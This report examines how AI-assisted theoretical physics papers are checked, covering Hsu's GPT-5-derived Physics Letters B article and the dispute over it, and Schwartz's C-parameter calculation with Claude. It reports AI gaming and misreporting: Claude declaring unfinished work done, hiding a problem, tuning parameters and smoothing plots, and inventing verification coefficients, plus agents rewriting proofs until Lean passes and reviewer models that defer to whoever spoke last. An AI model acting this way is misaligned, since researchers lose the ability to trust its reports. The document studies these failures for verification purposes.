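# Checking AI-assisted physics papers for errors

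## What it takes to check a theoretical physics paper

An AI-assisted physics paper is one for which a large language model (LLM) did much of the calculation, programming or writing. An LLM is a program that is trained on text and can write prose, derive formulas and write code. Physicists usually release such papers as preprints on the arXiv server before any journal has reviewed them. LLMs make mistakes, as human authors do, so anyone who wants to build on a paper needs a way to find its errors. This need became pressing in October 2026, when the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz released 36 preprints at once, made with the model Claude and a toolkit of programs called BootLoops.

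Physicists developed most of the available checks long before AI, to use on their own work and each other's. The checks differ greatly in what they can detect.

### The parts of a physics claim

A theoretical physics paper makes several claims together. It describes a setup, including assumptions about the system, and derives a result from it, usually a formula or a number. The result is meant to hold within some range of conditions. Publishing the paper also implies that the result is new and that it matters.

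A pendulum has all of these parts on a small scale. The setup is a small heavy weight at the end of a rigid, weightless rod of length L, which swings without friction under gravity of strength g after someone releases it at an angle θ from the vertical. (Angles here are in radians; one radian is about 57 degrees.) The result is the period T, the time for one swing out and back:

T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16)

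The part before the bracket is the school formula, which doesn't depend on how wide the pendulum swings. The bracket corrects for the width. Conservation of energy leads to an integral for the period that depends on the angle only through k = sin(θ/2). For small k, the integral gives a correction factor of 1 + k²/4, plus terms in k⁴ and higher powers. For small angles, sin(θ/2) is close to θ/2, so k² is close to θ²/4 and k²/4 is close to θ²/16.

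Any one part can be wrong while the rest is right. If the real pendulum is a uniform heavy rod with no weight at its end, its period is 18 per cent shorter than the formula gives, even though the algebra is correct. A student who writes θ²/2 for k² and also misremembers the 1/4 in the series as 1/8 still gets the correct result, θ²/16, despite the two false steps. At 90 degrees the formula is about 2 per cent too low, so a claim that it is accurate to one per cent at every angle would be false, even though the formula itself is right. A claim that the formula is new would also be false, because it has been in textbooks for generations.

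Errors in the setup are easy to overlook because every later step can be correct. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, describe a coding task in which the model had to simulate a set of quantum spins in contact with a "bath" of other spins. Given a vaguely worded request, the model could place both sets on the same lattice sites, which makes no physical sense because the system and its surroundings are distinct objects. A result can also be correct but of little interest. According to the summary of Schwartz's *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the connections that Claude found between distant fields were at first "often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable", and Schwartz brought in specialists from those fields to steer the work toward questions they cared about.

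### The usual checks, one by one

Suppose an author makes only the first of the student's two slips, writing θ²/2 instead of θ²/4. The printed correction factor is then 1 + θ²/8, and the correction term, θ²/8, is twice as large as it should be.

The quickest test is to check that both sides of an equation have the same units. Here they do, because √(L/g) is a time and an angle in radians has no unit. The test would catch √(g/L) written by mistake, but it cannot catch a wrong pure number, so θ²/8 passes, as would 40θ². The test is weaker still in the "natural" units particle physicists use, in which the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant both equal 1, because it can't detect a missing factor of either. Lu and colleagues noted that the models of early 2025 had trouble with this, mixing natural units with metric ones.

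The next check is to take limiting cases, where the answer is already known. As θ goes to zero, the formula must reduce to the one taught in school. The faulty version passes this test, as does any other formula whose correction vanishes at zero. The check covers only the terms that remain in the limit, and the new part of a research paper's result is often among those that vanish.

Symmetry arguments can rule out wrong answers with little effort. A pendulum released on the left has the same period as one released on the right, so the correction cannot change when θ changes sign. That rules out a term such as θ/16, but not θ²/8. Lu and colleagues give an example from quantum mechanics in which symmetry replaces the calculation entirely. If a force field is the same on both sides of a central point, a particle in a definite energy state has an average position of exactly zero, whatever the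 details of the field. Conservation laws work in a similar way, since a solution in which energy appears from nowhere is wrong wherever the mistake occurred. Designers of physics problems for models treat these tests as basic skills. *PhySense* (2025) groups its problems under symmetry, dimensional analysis and limiting cases, and *CMPhysBench* (2025) recommends that developers build unit checks, conservation laws and limit tests into how models generate answers.

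A second derivation is the first check on this list with a good chance of exposing the factor of two. A colleague who starts again from the energy equation will probably find the mistake, but one who starts from k² ≈ θ²/2 and redoes only the later algebra will confirm the wrong answer. Physicists therefore look for an independent check, a second calculation that shares as few assumptions, programs and inputs with the first as possible. Asking the same model to review its own work is a weak form of independent check. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a study of AI-assisted work in economic theory, recommends separating the prover from the checker and rewarding the checker for finding flaws. In its trials, a checker that searched for counterexamples, together with a numerical audit, caught errors that proof-writing alone had missed.

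A checker can test the formula without redoing the algebra by evaluating the original integral numerically at a few angles and comparing the results with the formula's values.

| Release angle | Correction factor from the integral | Correct formula, 1 + θ²/16 | Faulty formula, 1 + θ²/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.0005 | 1.0005 | 1.0010 |
| 30° | 1.0174 | 1.0171 | 1.0343 |
| 60° | 1.0732 | 1.0685 | 1.1371 |
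| 90° | 1.1803 | 1.1542 | 1.3084 |

For a pendulum one metre long, whose period is about two seconds, the two formulas differ by about a millisecond at 5 degrees. Someone checking to three digits at that angle would accept both. At 60 degrees the error in the faulty formula is obvious, so whether the check can catch it depends on the angle chosen.

The computed number can also be wrong. *BootLoops* (Schwartz 2026) illustrates this with Muller's recurrence, a standard example from numerical analysis. Each term is computed from the previous two by the rule x(n+1) = 111 − 1130/x(n) + 3000/(x(n)·x(n−1)), starting from 2 and −4. The hundredth term is very close to 6, but a computer working with 16 digits returns 100 with no warning, because rounding errors feed a second solution that grows about seventeenfold at each step. With 50 digits it still returns 100, so someone who repeated the calculation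 at 50 digits as a check would see two runs agree on a wrong answer. The result settles near 6 only beyond roughly 120 digits. Schwartz's remedy is ball arithmetic, in which every number carries a proven bound on its error. This can prove that two numbers differ, but if their error bounds overlap, the numbers may be equal or only very close.

Reproduction by others means that a different group reruns the programs or repeats the work from the published description. It is good at exposing missing inputs and tables that do not match the code. Many economics journals publish the data and programs behind an article. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated check on 4,452 such packages, which flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy need not overturn an article's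 conclusion. Errors can also survive a successful reproduction, since a program that contains θ²/8 will reproduce the same wrong periods every time. Partial checks also tend to get lost. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) describes a hypothetical paper whose key lemma one researcher checks while another runs the code and a later team finds that the result holds in a narrower range than stated. Their findings stay in private notes, referee reports or social media, so the next reader has to repeat the work.

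Journal referees know the field, so they are well placed to see that an assumption is unreasonable, that someone published the result ten years ago, or that nobody needs it. No other check on this list covers these problems. But referees seldom have time to redo a long derivation, so a wrong coefficient in the middle of one can get through. Automating review does not obviously help. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites a controlled test by Dycke and Gurevych, who found that programs that generate reviews can be largely insensitive to faulty reasoning in the papers they review.

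Experiment is the only check that tests the setup against nature. For the one-metre pendulum released at 60 degrees, the correct period is 2.15 seconds and the faulty formula gives 2.28, so timing ten swings with a stopwatch would expose the error. A mismatch would not reveal whether the algebra, the assumption of a weightless rod or the neglect of air resistance was to blame. Much of modern theory cannot be tested so directly. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) point out in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that nobody observes a quark or a Higgs boson directly; experimenters infer them statistically from detector signals, using simulations that have to model every step from the collision to the detector's response. An inaccurate simulation can produce a false discovery or hide a real one. In string theory and the more formal parts of quantum field theory (the framework behind particle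 physics), there is typically no experimental data.

### Plausible results and checked results

In this report, a result is plausible if it reads well and agrees with expectation, but nobody has tested it in a way that could show it wrong. A result is checked once it has passed a stated test that a wrong result would probably have failed. The formula with θ²/8 and the correct formula both pass the tests of units, zero angle and left-right symmetry, so after those tests both are still only plausible.

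The second definition depends heavily on the word "probably". Suppose half the formulas in a set are wrong, and every correct one passes a certain test. If nine in ten of the wrong formulas also pass, 47 per cent of those that pass are still wrong. If only one in twenty of the wrong ones passes, the share falls to about 5 per cent. A long list of passed tests can therefore mean very little if most wrong formulas would pass each test and the tests tend to miss the same errors. The definition also implies that "checked" always refers to a particular part of the claim. The comparison at 60 degrees tests the coefficient, but not whether the rod is really weightless or whether the result is new.

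Grosso and colleagues describe the same problem in experimental work. A model trained to imitate a particle detector may produce single events that look entirely realistic, while the statistical pattern across many events is wrong in a way that checking one event at a time would never reveal.

### Why physics resists automatic verification

Mathematicians can check their work more completely by writing formal proofs in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A computer can check less of a physics paper this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and LLMs in theoretical physics research*, Guzmán Monsalve and Karamitsos (2025) explain that many results in physics hold only in certain regimes, such as weak fields or low energies, and that an answer may depend on hidden assumptions and physical judgment.

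Approximation is the most common obstacle. A program that tests for equality would reject both pendulum formulas at 60 degrees, since neither 1.0685 nor 1.1371 equals 1.0732. A physicist accepts the first formula because the next term of the series, 11θ⁴/3072, is about 0.004 at that angle and accounts for nearly all of the gap. A sharper test is to compare the errors at 60 and 30 degrees. The correct formula's error shrinks about seventeenfold, as expected when the leading neglected term is proportional to θ⁴, while the faulty formula's error shrinks less than fourfold. A program can make this comparison, but someone first has to decide that it is the right one.

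The formula for an approximation often doesn't include the condition that makes it valid. For example, perturbation theory, a standard method in quantum mechanics, calculates the energy of a complicated system by adding a small correction to the energy of a simple one. It works only if the disturbance that makes the system complicated is weak compared with the gaps between the simple system's energy levels. Lu and colleagues warned that the model may apply the method without checking or mentioning this condition. The result could then be wrong even though every line of the algebra is correct.

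Two correct formulas can look different because they follow different conventions. Guzmán Monsalve and Karamitsos show two models' answers to a question about a theory of gravity: how does the function F that multiplies the curvature of space-time change when all distances are rescaled by a factor Ω? The first answer divides F by Ω² and the second multiplies it by Ω². Both are right about this term, because the first defines the new distances as Ω times the old and the second defines the old as Ω times the new. (The first answer was wrong about other terms.) Comparing the formulas symbol by symbol would have marked one of them as an error. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a quantum field theory test that had to allow for such differences even though it has a reference answer to every problem. A computer algebra program first compares the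 model's formula with the reference, and if it finds no match, a second model judges whether the two are mathematically and physically equivalent.

Some areas of physics also lack agreed axioms from which a proof could start. In *DualityCert*, Yu (2026) takes the example of Seiberg duality, the statement that two different theories of a certain kind describe the same physics at low energies. Physicists believe it because it has passed a series of consistency checks, and Yu turned several of these into a program. For instance, the program computes certain exact numbers from the particle content of each theory and requires them to agree. A pair that fails none of the tests receives a certificate, which means that the program found no inconsistency in what it tested. Yu is careful not to call this a proof. The program leaves out at least one known condition and compares some properties only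 up to a fixed level of complexity. Yu also had to make it reject exact copies, since a theory paired with itself trivially passes every matching test.

A machine check may not test the claim a paper actually makes. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim in the paper, the artefact that someone runs (a program, a formal theorem or a simulation) and the resulting verdict. A sound tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it doesn't ensure that the artefact matches the claim. For example, a program can correctly confirm that an integral expands to 1 + θ²/8 even if the integral has the wrong k in it.

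### What changes when a model drafts the paper

Before LLMs, pages of tidy algebra in clear prose suggested that somebody had spent months on the problem, and people who spend that long on a problem tend to find their own mistakes. This was never strong evidence that a paper was correct, but editors and readers used it to decide which manuscripts deserved attention.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some measure of how far that signal has decayed. The study covered 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024, and used a statistical test on the abstracts to identify those probably written with an LLM. More complex writing went with a lower chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among these papers, but a higher chance among the rest. The study found the same reversal in referees' scores at a large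 machine-learning conference. Publication is a rough measure of quality, and the detection method misses authors who edit heavily. The models of that period were also far weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may well have changed. *Theorist Toolbox* offers smaller but more direct evidence: of three AI-assisted drafts in economic theory, the one that looked most finished had been verified least. It treats this as a single demonstration that a draft's polish may not reflect how thoroughly it has been checked.

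Working code is also weaker evidence than it used to be. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, notes that generated programs may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it issues commands, runs programs and reads their output. It usually fixes crashes itself, so the errors that reach the reader are more likely to be ones that produce no error message.

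A test is good evidence when an author applies it once, at the end. It is weaker evidence when an agent can see the outcome and revise until the test passes, because the agent may pass it by changing the claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* describes this happening with formal proofs. When acceptance by Lean is the only criterion, the model keeps rewriting its translation until Lean accepts it, and may replace the author's argument along the way. Yu guarded against this when asking models to repair 145 deliberately broken duality claims. For 111 of them, the final test examined longer combinations of fields than the tests whose outcomes the models could see while they worked.

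Researchers who use AI also tend to produce papers faster. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted LLMs then posted about 36 per cent more papers on arXiv than comparable authors who had not. Those models mainly helped with the writing, whereas current models also do the calculations. Schwartz reports in *vibe physics*, an account of an earlier project with Claude, that the kind of paper that usually takes a year took two weeks, and that his own expertise in the subject was "essential for evaluating its accuracy".

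## The Physics Letters B paper built on GPT-5's idea, and the dispute over it

In late 2025, about a year before Schwartz released the BootLoops preprints, the physicist Steve Hsu of Michigan State University announced what he believed was the first theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI, OpenAI's GPT-5. *Physics Letters B* had accepted the article after peer review. Greg Brockman of OpenAI shared the news, and by Hsu's estimate about half a million people saw his post. Within days Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that the question was decades old and that the article's main test did not measure what Hsu said it did. Other physicists have since agreed with him about the test, and one found another mistake in the argument.

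### A test for nonlinear quantum theories

In quantum mechanics, a system's state fixes the probabilities of everything anyone could measure on it. The Schrödinger equation describes how the state Ψ changes with time t:

iħ dΨ/dt = HΨ

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and H, the Hamiltonian, is an operator (a rule that turns one state into another) that represents the system's energy. The equation is linear because H does not depend on Ψ. The sum of two solutions is therefore also a solution, and the parts of a superposition, such as a particle that is both here and there, evolve without disturbing each other. Ripples on a pond pass through each other in much the same way, but only if they are small. Kibble (1978), in *Relativistic Models of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, noted that everywhere else in physics linearity is only an approximation, and in the 1980s the Nobel laureate Steven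 Weinberg worked out how quantum mechanics might depart from it. In theories like his, the Hamiltonian contains an extra term that depends on the state, for example through the average value of a measurable quantity.

Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks whether a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics can be consistent with relativity. Observers who move differently disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so there is no single correct way to slice space-time into successive moments. Physicists call a choice of slices a foliation, and predictions must not depend on which one is used. In the 1940s Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger found a form of the Schrödinger equation that moves a slice forward at one place at a time. Not even light can travel between two points x and y on the same slice. Moving the slice forward at x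 and then at y must give the same state as doing it in the opposite order.

In an ordinary linear theory, this works if H(x) and H(y) commute, meaning that H(x)H(y) = H(y)H(x), where H(x) is the part of the Hamiltonian at the point x. The rule that operators at two such points always commute is called microcausality.

GPT-5 supplied the version for nonlinear theories. If H(x) gains a state-dependent term N(x), the order can matter in a new way, because moving the slice at y changes the state and may thereby change the extra term at x. With G(x) for the sum H(x) + N(x), the condition is

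G(x)G(y) − G(y)G(x) + iħ[δ_yN(x) − δ_xN(y)] = 0

when applied to any allowed state. The symbol δ_yN(x) stands for the change in N(x) that results from a small move at y.

Hsu applied this to three theories. The one closest to Weinberg's is local, meaning its extra term at each point depends only on an average at that same point. It satisfies the condition as long as microcausality holds. Another theory, in which the extra term also depends on averages at other places, fails. By Hsu's calculation, a model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran also fails. Its extra term at x depends on averages in the past light cone of x, the region from which a signal no faster than light could have reached x.

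Hsu then argued that the local theory doesn't escape the problem either. In a linear theory, one fixed operator carries every state forward in time and preserves microcausality. In a nonlinear theory, this operator depends on the state, so "there is no guarantee" that distant operators still commute later. Elsewhere in the article, Hsu made the stronger claim that microcausality "cannot be consistently maintained".

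### How Hsu and the models produced the article

Hsu said on his podcast *Manifold* that he had been testing how well several models understood his old papers, and had not set out to write an AI-generated one. In one of those papers, written about ten years earlier, he and Chiu Man Ho had concluded that nonlinear terms would instantly entangle distant objects, so that a single joint state would describe both and neither would have a definite state of its own. Hsu asked GPT-5 to compare nonlinearity in simple quantum mechanics with its treatment in quantum field theory, where he noted that it must involve the state of the whole field. GPT-5 summarised the old paper correctly, then offered to show, in Tomonaga and Schwinger's formalism, why such a theory "cannot remain foliation independent without collapsing back to linear dynamics". Hsu accepted, and the reply contained the condition above.

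He developed the rest with a procedure he calls "generate and verify". One model produces a step of the research, such as a derivation. Hsu gives the output to a different model, or to a fresh copy of the same one, with a short prompt that tells it to act as a world-class theoretical physicist, review each equation and each step of reasoning, and identify and summarise all problems. A model then revises the work in response to the criticism, and the cycle repeats. Hsu treats agreement among several models as fairly good evidence that a step is right and persistent disagreement as a strong warning, but he makes the final decision himself.

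GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max did most of this work. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the last rounds of verification. He also ran the result through Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind research tool, which returned a favourable report.

The procedure did catch mistakes. At one stage a model suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which derives results from a short list of formal assumptions. The verifiers never reached a verdict, so Hsu had to study the subject himself. He concluded that the suggestion was wrong because a nonlinear theory probably violates the theorems' assumptions.

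The journal's referee asked Hsu to test the Kaplan–Rajendran model, which he had not looked at in detail before. GPT-5 worked out how the past light cones of x and y overlap. Gemini and Qwen-Max at first got a different result, which Hsu judged wrong, but after several cycles their result matched GPT-5's. Hsu checked the calculation himself. The version that passed review contained the condition, its application to the three theories, and the conclusion that nonlinear evolution does not preserve microcausality.

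### Oppenheim's two objections

Oppenheim (2025), in *We are in the era of Science Slop*, at first did not object to the mathematics in Hsu's paper. He thought the paper was unnecessary because Nicolas Gisin in 1990 and Joseph Polchinski soon afterwards had shown that Weinberg's kind of nonlinearity allows faster-than-light signals. Hsu had cited both, but Oppenheim saw no explanation of what the new formalism added to their result.

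On 7 December 2025 he updated the post with a more serious charge, that the condition does not test for nonlinearity at all. He made the argument in a short manuscript, *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim 2025). For each of Hsu's three nonlinear theories, Oppenheim wrote down a linear counterpart by replacing the average with the operator itself. He then applied the condition to all six theories and compared the results.

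| What the Hamiltonian's term at a point depends on | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities at the same point | Passes | Passes, if microcausality holds |
| Quantities at other places | Fails | Fails |
| Quantities in the point's past light cone | Fails | Fails |

The two columns are the same. Whether a theory passes depends on whether its Hamiltonian is local, and making it nonlinear changes nothing.

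The theory that passes is also the one that Gisin and Polchinski had shown to be problematic. Oppenheim explains why with an example in which Alice and Bob are far apart and share a pair of entangled particles whose spins are always opposite. Let Z be +1 if Bob's particle has spin up and −1 if it has spin down, and suppose that Bob's Hamiltonian contains the term λ⟨Z⟩Z, where ⟨Z⟩ is the average of Z and λ is a constant. Before either of them measures, up and down are equally likely, so ⟨Z⟩ and the term are both zero. If Alice then measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's particle is down, so ⟨Z⟩ is −1 and the term instantly becomes nonzero, however far away he is.

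Alice can use this to send a message. Suppose she measures along an axis tilted by 45 degrees. Her two possible results leave Bob's spin pointing in opposite directions, and the extra term then makes it rotate about the vertical, clockwise in one case and anticlockwise in the other. After a quarter turn, Bob's spin leans towards the same side in both cases. If he then measures along that horizontal direction, he gets a positive result for about 85 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent if Alice had left her particles alone. With enough pairs, he can tell whether she measured.

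GPT-5's condition cannot detect any of this, because it compares small forward moves of a slice and involves no measurement or entanglement.

The charge that the question was already settled is weaker, because Gisin and Polchinski's argument certainly rules out Weinberg's original proposal but not every nonlinear theory. The message gets through only if Alice's measurement changes Bob's state immediately. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, construct a nonlinear theory in which the change spreads no faster than light, and argue that it allows no faster-than-light signals. Kaplan and Rajendran also designed their model to avoid such signals. Kajuri, a physicist whose *AI's First Physics Paper* covers both sides in detail, calls the attempt to rule that model out "a valid unsolved problem". Oppenheim disagrees and holds that Gisin and Polchinski's argument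 applies to it too.

### The step that fails

Contrary to the table above, Hsu argues in his article that the local theory fails too, because microcausality breaks down. If he were right, the condition would rule out nonlinear theories after all. Kajuri noticed that the argument shows only that microcausality might fail, and suspected that it holds in a local theory.

In February 2026 the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi published *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, which proves that the local theory satisfies GPT-5's condition without any proviso. Diósi accepts that the operator U that carries the system forward depends on the starting state. But for any given starting state, U is an ordinary unitary operator, so U followed by its inverse U† changes nothing. Two measurable quantities A and B become U†AU and U†BU, and their product is U†ABU because the U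 and U† in the middle cancel. So if AB = BA at the start, the evolved quantities also commute, and Hsu's general conclusion does not follow.

Hsu had also cited instant entanglement in support, a result from his older paper with Ho. Diósi points out that the nonlinear term in that paper was itself nonlocal. A local term doesn't entangle systems that start out unentangled. *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (Diósi, 2026) later extended the proof to any Hamiltonian that depends on the state through averages, as long as nobody makes a measurement.

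Oppenheim and Diósi disagree about whether the condition is a good test. Oppenheim counts faster-than-light signals as a violation of relativity, so he thinks the condition accepts a theory it should reject. Diósi distinguishes foliation independence, which the local theory has, from causality, which it loses once measurements are included. He considers the condition a proper test of foliation independence and says that Hsu misread its result. On either view, the article gives no reason to think that nonlinearity itself conflicts with foliation independence. By November 2026, Fedida and Kent had written that the claim that nonlinear theories typically violate the condition "was rebutted", and that what matters is whether the Hamiltonian is local.

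Their work may also affect Hsu's result for the Kaplan–Rajendran model. In their theory, as in that model, the Hamiltonian at x depends on averages in the past of x. Their theory still satisfies the condition because a small move at y cannot change anything in the past of x. If the same is true of Kaplan and Rajendran's averages, the Kaplan–Rajendran model would also satisfy the condition. Kajuri had considered that model's failure to satisfy it potentially the most important result in Hsu's article.

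In a comment under Oppenheim's post, Hsu defended the work by writing that physicists still propose nonlinear theories, that conclusive no-go theorems are notoriously hard to produce, and that the question deserves a closer look within quantum field theory. He also suggested that the new condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, since the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails it. Kajuri likewise thinks the condition could be useful for exposing nonlocality hidden in a theory's dependence on the state. On the podcast, Hsu described the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so a theory that passes may still be wrong. That is a fair answer to the complaint that a bad theory passes, but it does not support the claim about microcausality. Hsu was more cautious about that claim on the podcast, where he called the survival of microcausality "questionable". Diósi thanks him for helpful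 correspondence, but by early December 2026 Hsu had posted neither a revised version nor a formal reply on arXiv.

### Why the cross-checking missed it

The verifier models missed two flaws. The test was a poor fit for the question, but the equation itself was correct, so a prompt to review each equation and each step gave the models little reason to notice the mismatch. They also accepted the flawed inference about microcausality, even though it was a step of reasoning in the text and the prompt told them to check each step.

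Adding more models helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. If each of five models misses an error one time in five, and their misses are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if every model misses the same tenth of errors, at least one error in ten will get through however many models are used. Current models learn from much the same papers and textbooks, so they probably miss some of the same errors. The verifiers also started from the first model's derivation instead of working from scratch, so their agreement is a weak independent check. This weakness applies to the Kaplan–Rajendran calculation, where two of the three models disagreed at first and changed their answers in later rounds.

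Oppenheim asked newer models to review the published article, and GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all failed to find the flaw. Gemini described the article as a breakthrough, then reversed its assessment when he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 did notice that the article made no new contribution, and after Oppenheim explained the flaw, it called his challenge "exactly the right one". A model that agrees with whoever spoke last adds little as a referee. Oppenheim saw the same pattern with a paper in *Nature*. His test was informal, and those models are now a year old.

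Hsu relied on human expertise to catch errors the models missed. He warned that non-experts, even PhD students, would use AI to produce large volumes of "subtly incorrect output". But in this case Hsu was not independent of the models, because they had started from his earlier paper. GPT-5 had also generated the conclusion, which matched that paper's, before doing any calculation. Someone who knew the field but had no stake in the earlier result, such as Diósi, was better placed to question it.

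Mathematicians use similar loops. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a proving agent built on a generate–verify loop, explains why such a loop is not enough, and then describes a larger system organised as a research group of agents.

### Was it new?

Hsu knew that a model might be repeating something from its training data, so he repeatedly asked many models to search carefully for earlier versions of the Tomonaga–Schwinger conditions for state-dependent quantum mechanics. They found none, and no physicist came forward with one after publication, so the conditions may well be new.

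A search for an equation may miss earlier papers that answer the same question or undermine the method. Kibble's 1978 paper concerns relativistic field theories whose parameters depend on the state through local averages, the type that Hsu's article concluded could not work. *Is there a relativistic nonlinear generalization of quantum mechanics?* (2007) answers its title question with "Yes, there is." Neither paper is in Hsu's reference list. Even if neither contains GPT-5's equation, either could have prompted Hsu to ask why its conclusion differed from his.

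Kajuri found another gap. In the late 1990s, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that, in more than two space-time dimensions, moving even the simplest quantum field between arbitrary slices does not in general correspond to a unitary operator on the usual space of states. This casts doubt on the equation Hsu's article starts from. Hsu replied that their result concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas his condition involves only tiny moves. Kajuri asked Varadarajan about this, and he answered that the tiny moves are ill-defined as well. A reformulated version of the condition might still work.

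Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, explains that novelty is hard to establish because companies do not release their training data in searchable form, and an earlier result may be there in different notation or another language. When users ask a model about a result, the answer is usually only that it could not be found, and they then declare the result new. Mossel recommends that researchers publish the full transcript along with any discovery they attribute to a model.

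### What the article disclosed

In the acknowledgements of the journal article, Hsu wrote that he had used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", and that he took full responsibility for the content. He did not say there that the main idea and the central equation came from GPT-5. He disclosed that in a companion paper, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, where he reports that the idea "originated de novo from GPT-5" and that the models did calculations, found errors and generated the finished paper.

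Gary Ruben, a commenter on Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, found this surprising and thought it would break the journal's rules on acknowledgement. Woit replied that some people wanted Hsu to list the model as a co-author, and that Hsu is an AI entrepreneur with an interest in promoting the idea that AI can do theoretical physics.

Hsu's announcement centered on GPT-5's role, and both Oppenheim and Kajuri praised his openness. Kajuri could judge who had contributed what because the companion paper includes the prompt and part of the reply. Readers can't tell this from the journal article alone. Kajuri thought Hsu's mention of the whole field was "a pretty big pointer" that made Tomonaga and Schwinger's formalism a natural choice, but that the step from there to the condition was a neat idea of GPT-5's own.

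## One paper supervised closely: the C-parameter calculation written with Claude

Hsu had several models check one another's work. In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz tried a stricter arrangement. He had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 carry out an entire particle-physics calculation, which he checked against his own calculations without ever showing them to the model. He posted the result in January 2026 as *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026). His essay *vibe physics* describes the errors he found along the way. He also released some of the model's notes and a flawed draft, so outsiders can see the mistakes in their original form.

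### The shoulder at three quarters

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can turn into a quark and an antiquark, often with one or more gluons, the carriers of the strong force. Each of these produces a narrow spray of particles called a jet. The C-parameter describes the shape of the whole event with one number. To compute it, physicists divide the spread of momentum among three perpendicular directions, in shares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ that add up to 1:

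C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

Two jets flying back to back have shares of 1, 0 and 0, so C is 0. Particles flying out evenly in all directions give C = 1. If all the momenta lie in one plane, one share is zero and C is at most 3/4. Three particles whose momenta add up to zero always lie in a plane, so C cannot exceed 3/4 for a quark, an antiquark and a single gluon. It reaches 3/4 when the three have equal energies and fly apart at 120 degrees. C can exceed 3/4 only if there is a fourth particle and some momentum out of the plane.

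Theorists use a series in powers of the strong force's strength, about 0.118, to calculate how often each value of C occurs. The first term drops abruptly to zero at C = 3/4. Just above that point, the next term contains ln c and ln²c, where c = (8/3)(C − 3/4), and these grow without limit as c approaches zero. The prediction therefore spikes to infinity beside the step, which cannot be right. Physicists call this feature a Sudakov shoulder.

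The remedy is resummation, which adds up the largest logarithms from every term of the series. The series 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + … shows why this helps. At x = 10, its first four running totals are 1, −9, 41 and about −126, but the complete series equals e⁻ˣ, a tiny positive number.

Stefano Catani and Bryan Webber explained the C-parameter's shoulder in 1997 and summed its largest logarithms. *Sudakov Shoulder Resummation for Thrust and Heavy Jet Mass* (Bhattacharya, Schwartz and Zhang, 2022) reached the next level of accuracy for two related event-shape measures. Doing the same for the C-parameter was an obvious next step, and Schwartz chose it because it resembled a project for a second-year graduate student and he was confident he could do it himself and check every step.

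### Two weeks of text prompts

Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the paper from a single prompt, and all failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each draft a plan, and merged the plans into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked in Claude Code, a program that lets the model edit files and run commands. It kept a separate file of notes on each task so it could look up earlier results. Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, for example, is a review of the 2022 paper, which served as the template.

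Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts. He never edited a file or pasted in his own calculations, although he could pass on output from GPT or Gemini.

The project took 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts and about 36 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The simulations used about 40 hours of computing time. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours supervising, which averages about one message every four seconds, so most of the messages presumably passed between the model and its tools. He doesn't say how much the project cost. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student, but nobody ran the project either way for comparison.

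Claude finished a first pass through the stages in about two and a half hours. By the end of the third day there was a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Most of the remaining time went into finding its errors.

### The errors Schwartz found

| What the model did | How it looked | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage | An announcement that it was ready for the second | Comparison with the plan |
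| Got factors of 2 and histogram bins wrong in the simulation | Code that ran | Several attempts to match theory and simulation |
| Omitted results, or printed formulas that differed from its notes | A complete section | Checking the note files one by one |
| Covered up a problem with a term containing ln 3 | A finished formula | A question about that term |
| Adjusted parameters until plots agreed | Good agreement | Schwartz's close reading of the draft |
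| Left out part of the uncertainty and smoothed a curve | A convincing plot with an error band | Schwartz's scrutiny of a plot that was "too good" |
| Took part of the central formula from another problem | A natural-looking formula | Hours of work by Schwartz |
| Asserted, without deriving it, how low-energy particles change C | A plain statement of fact | A request to start from scratch |
| Invented coefficients in documents meant to verify the formulas | A successful verification | Comparison with the paper, which did not contain them |
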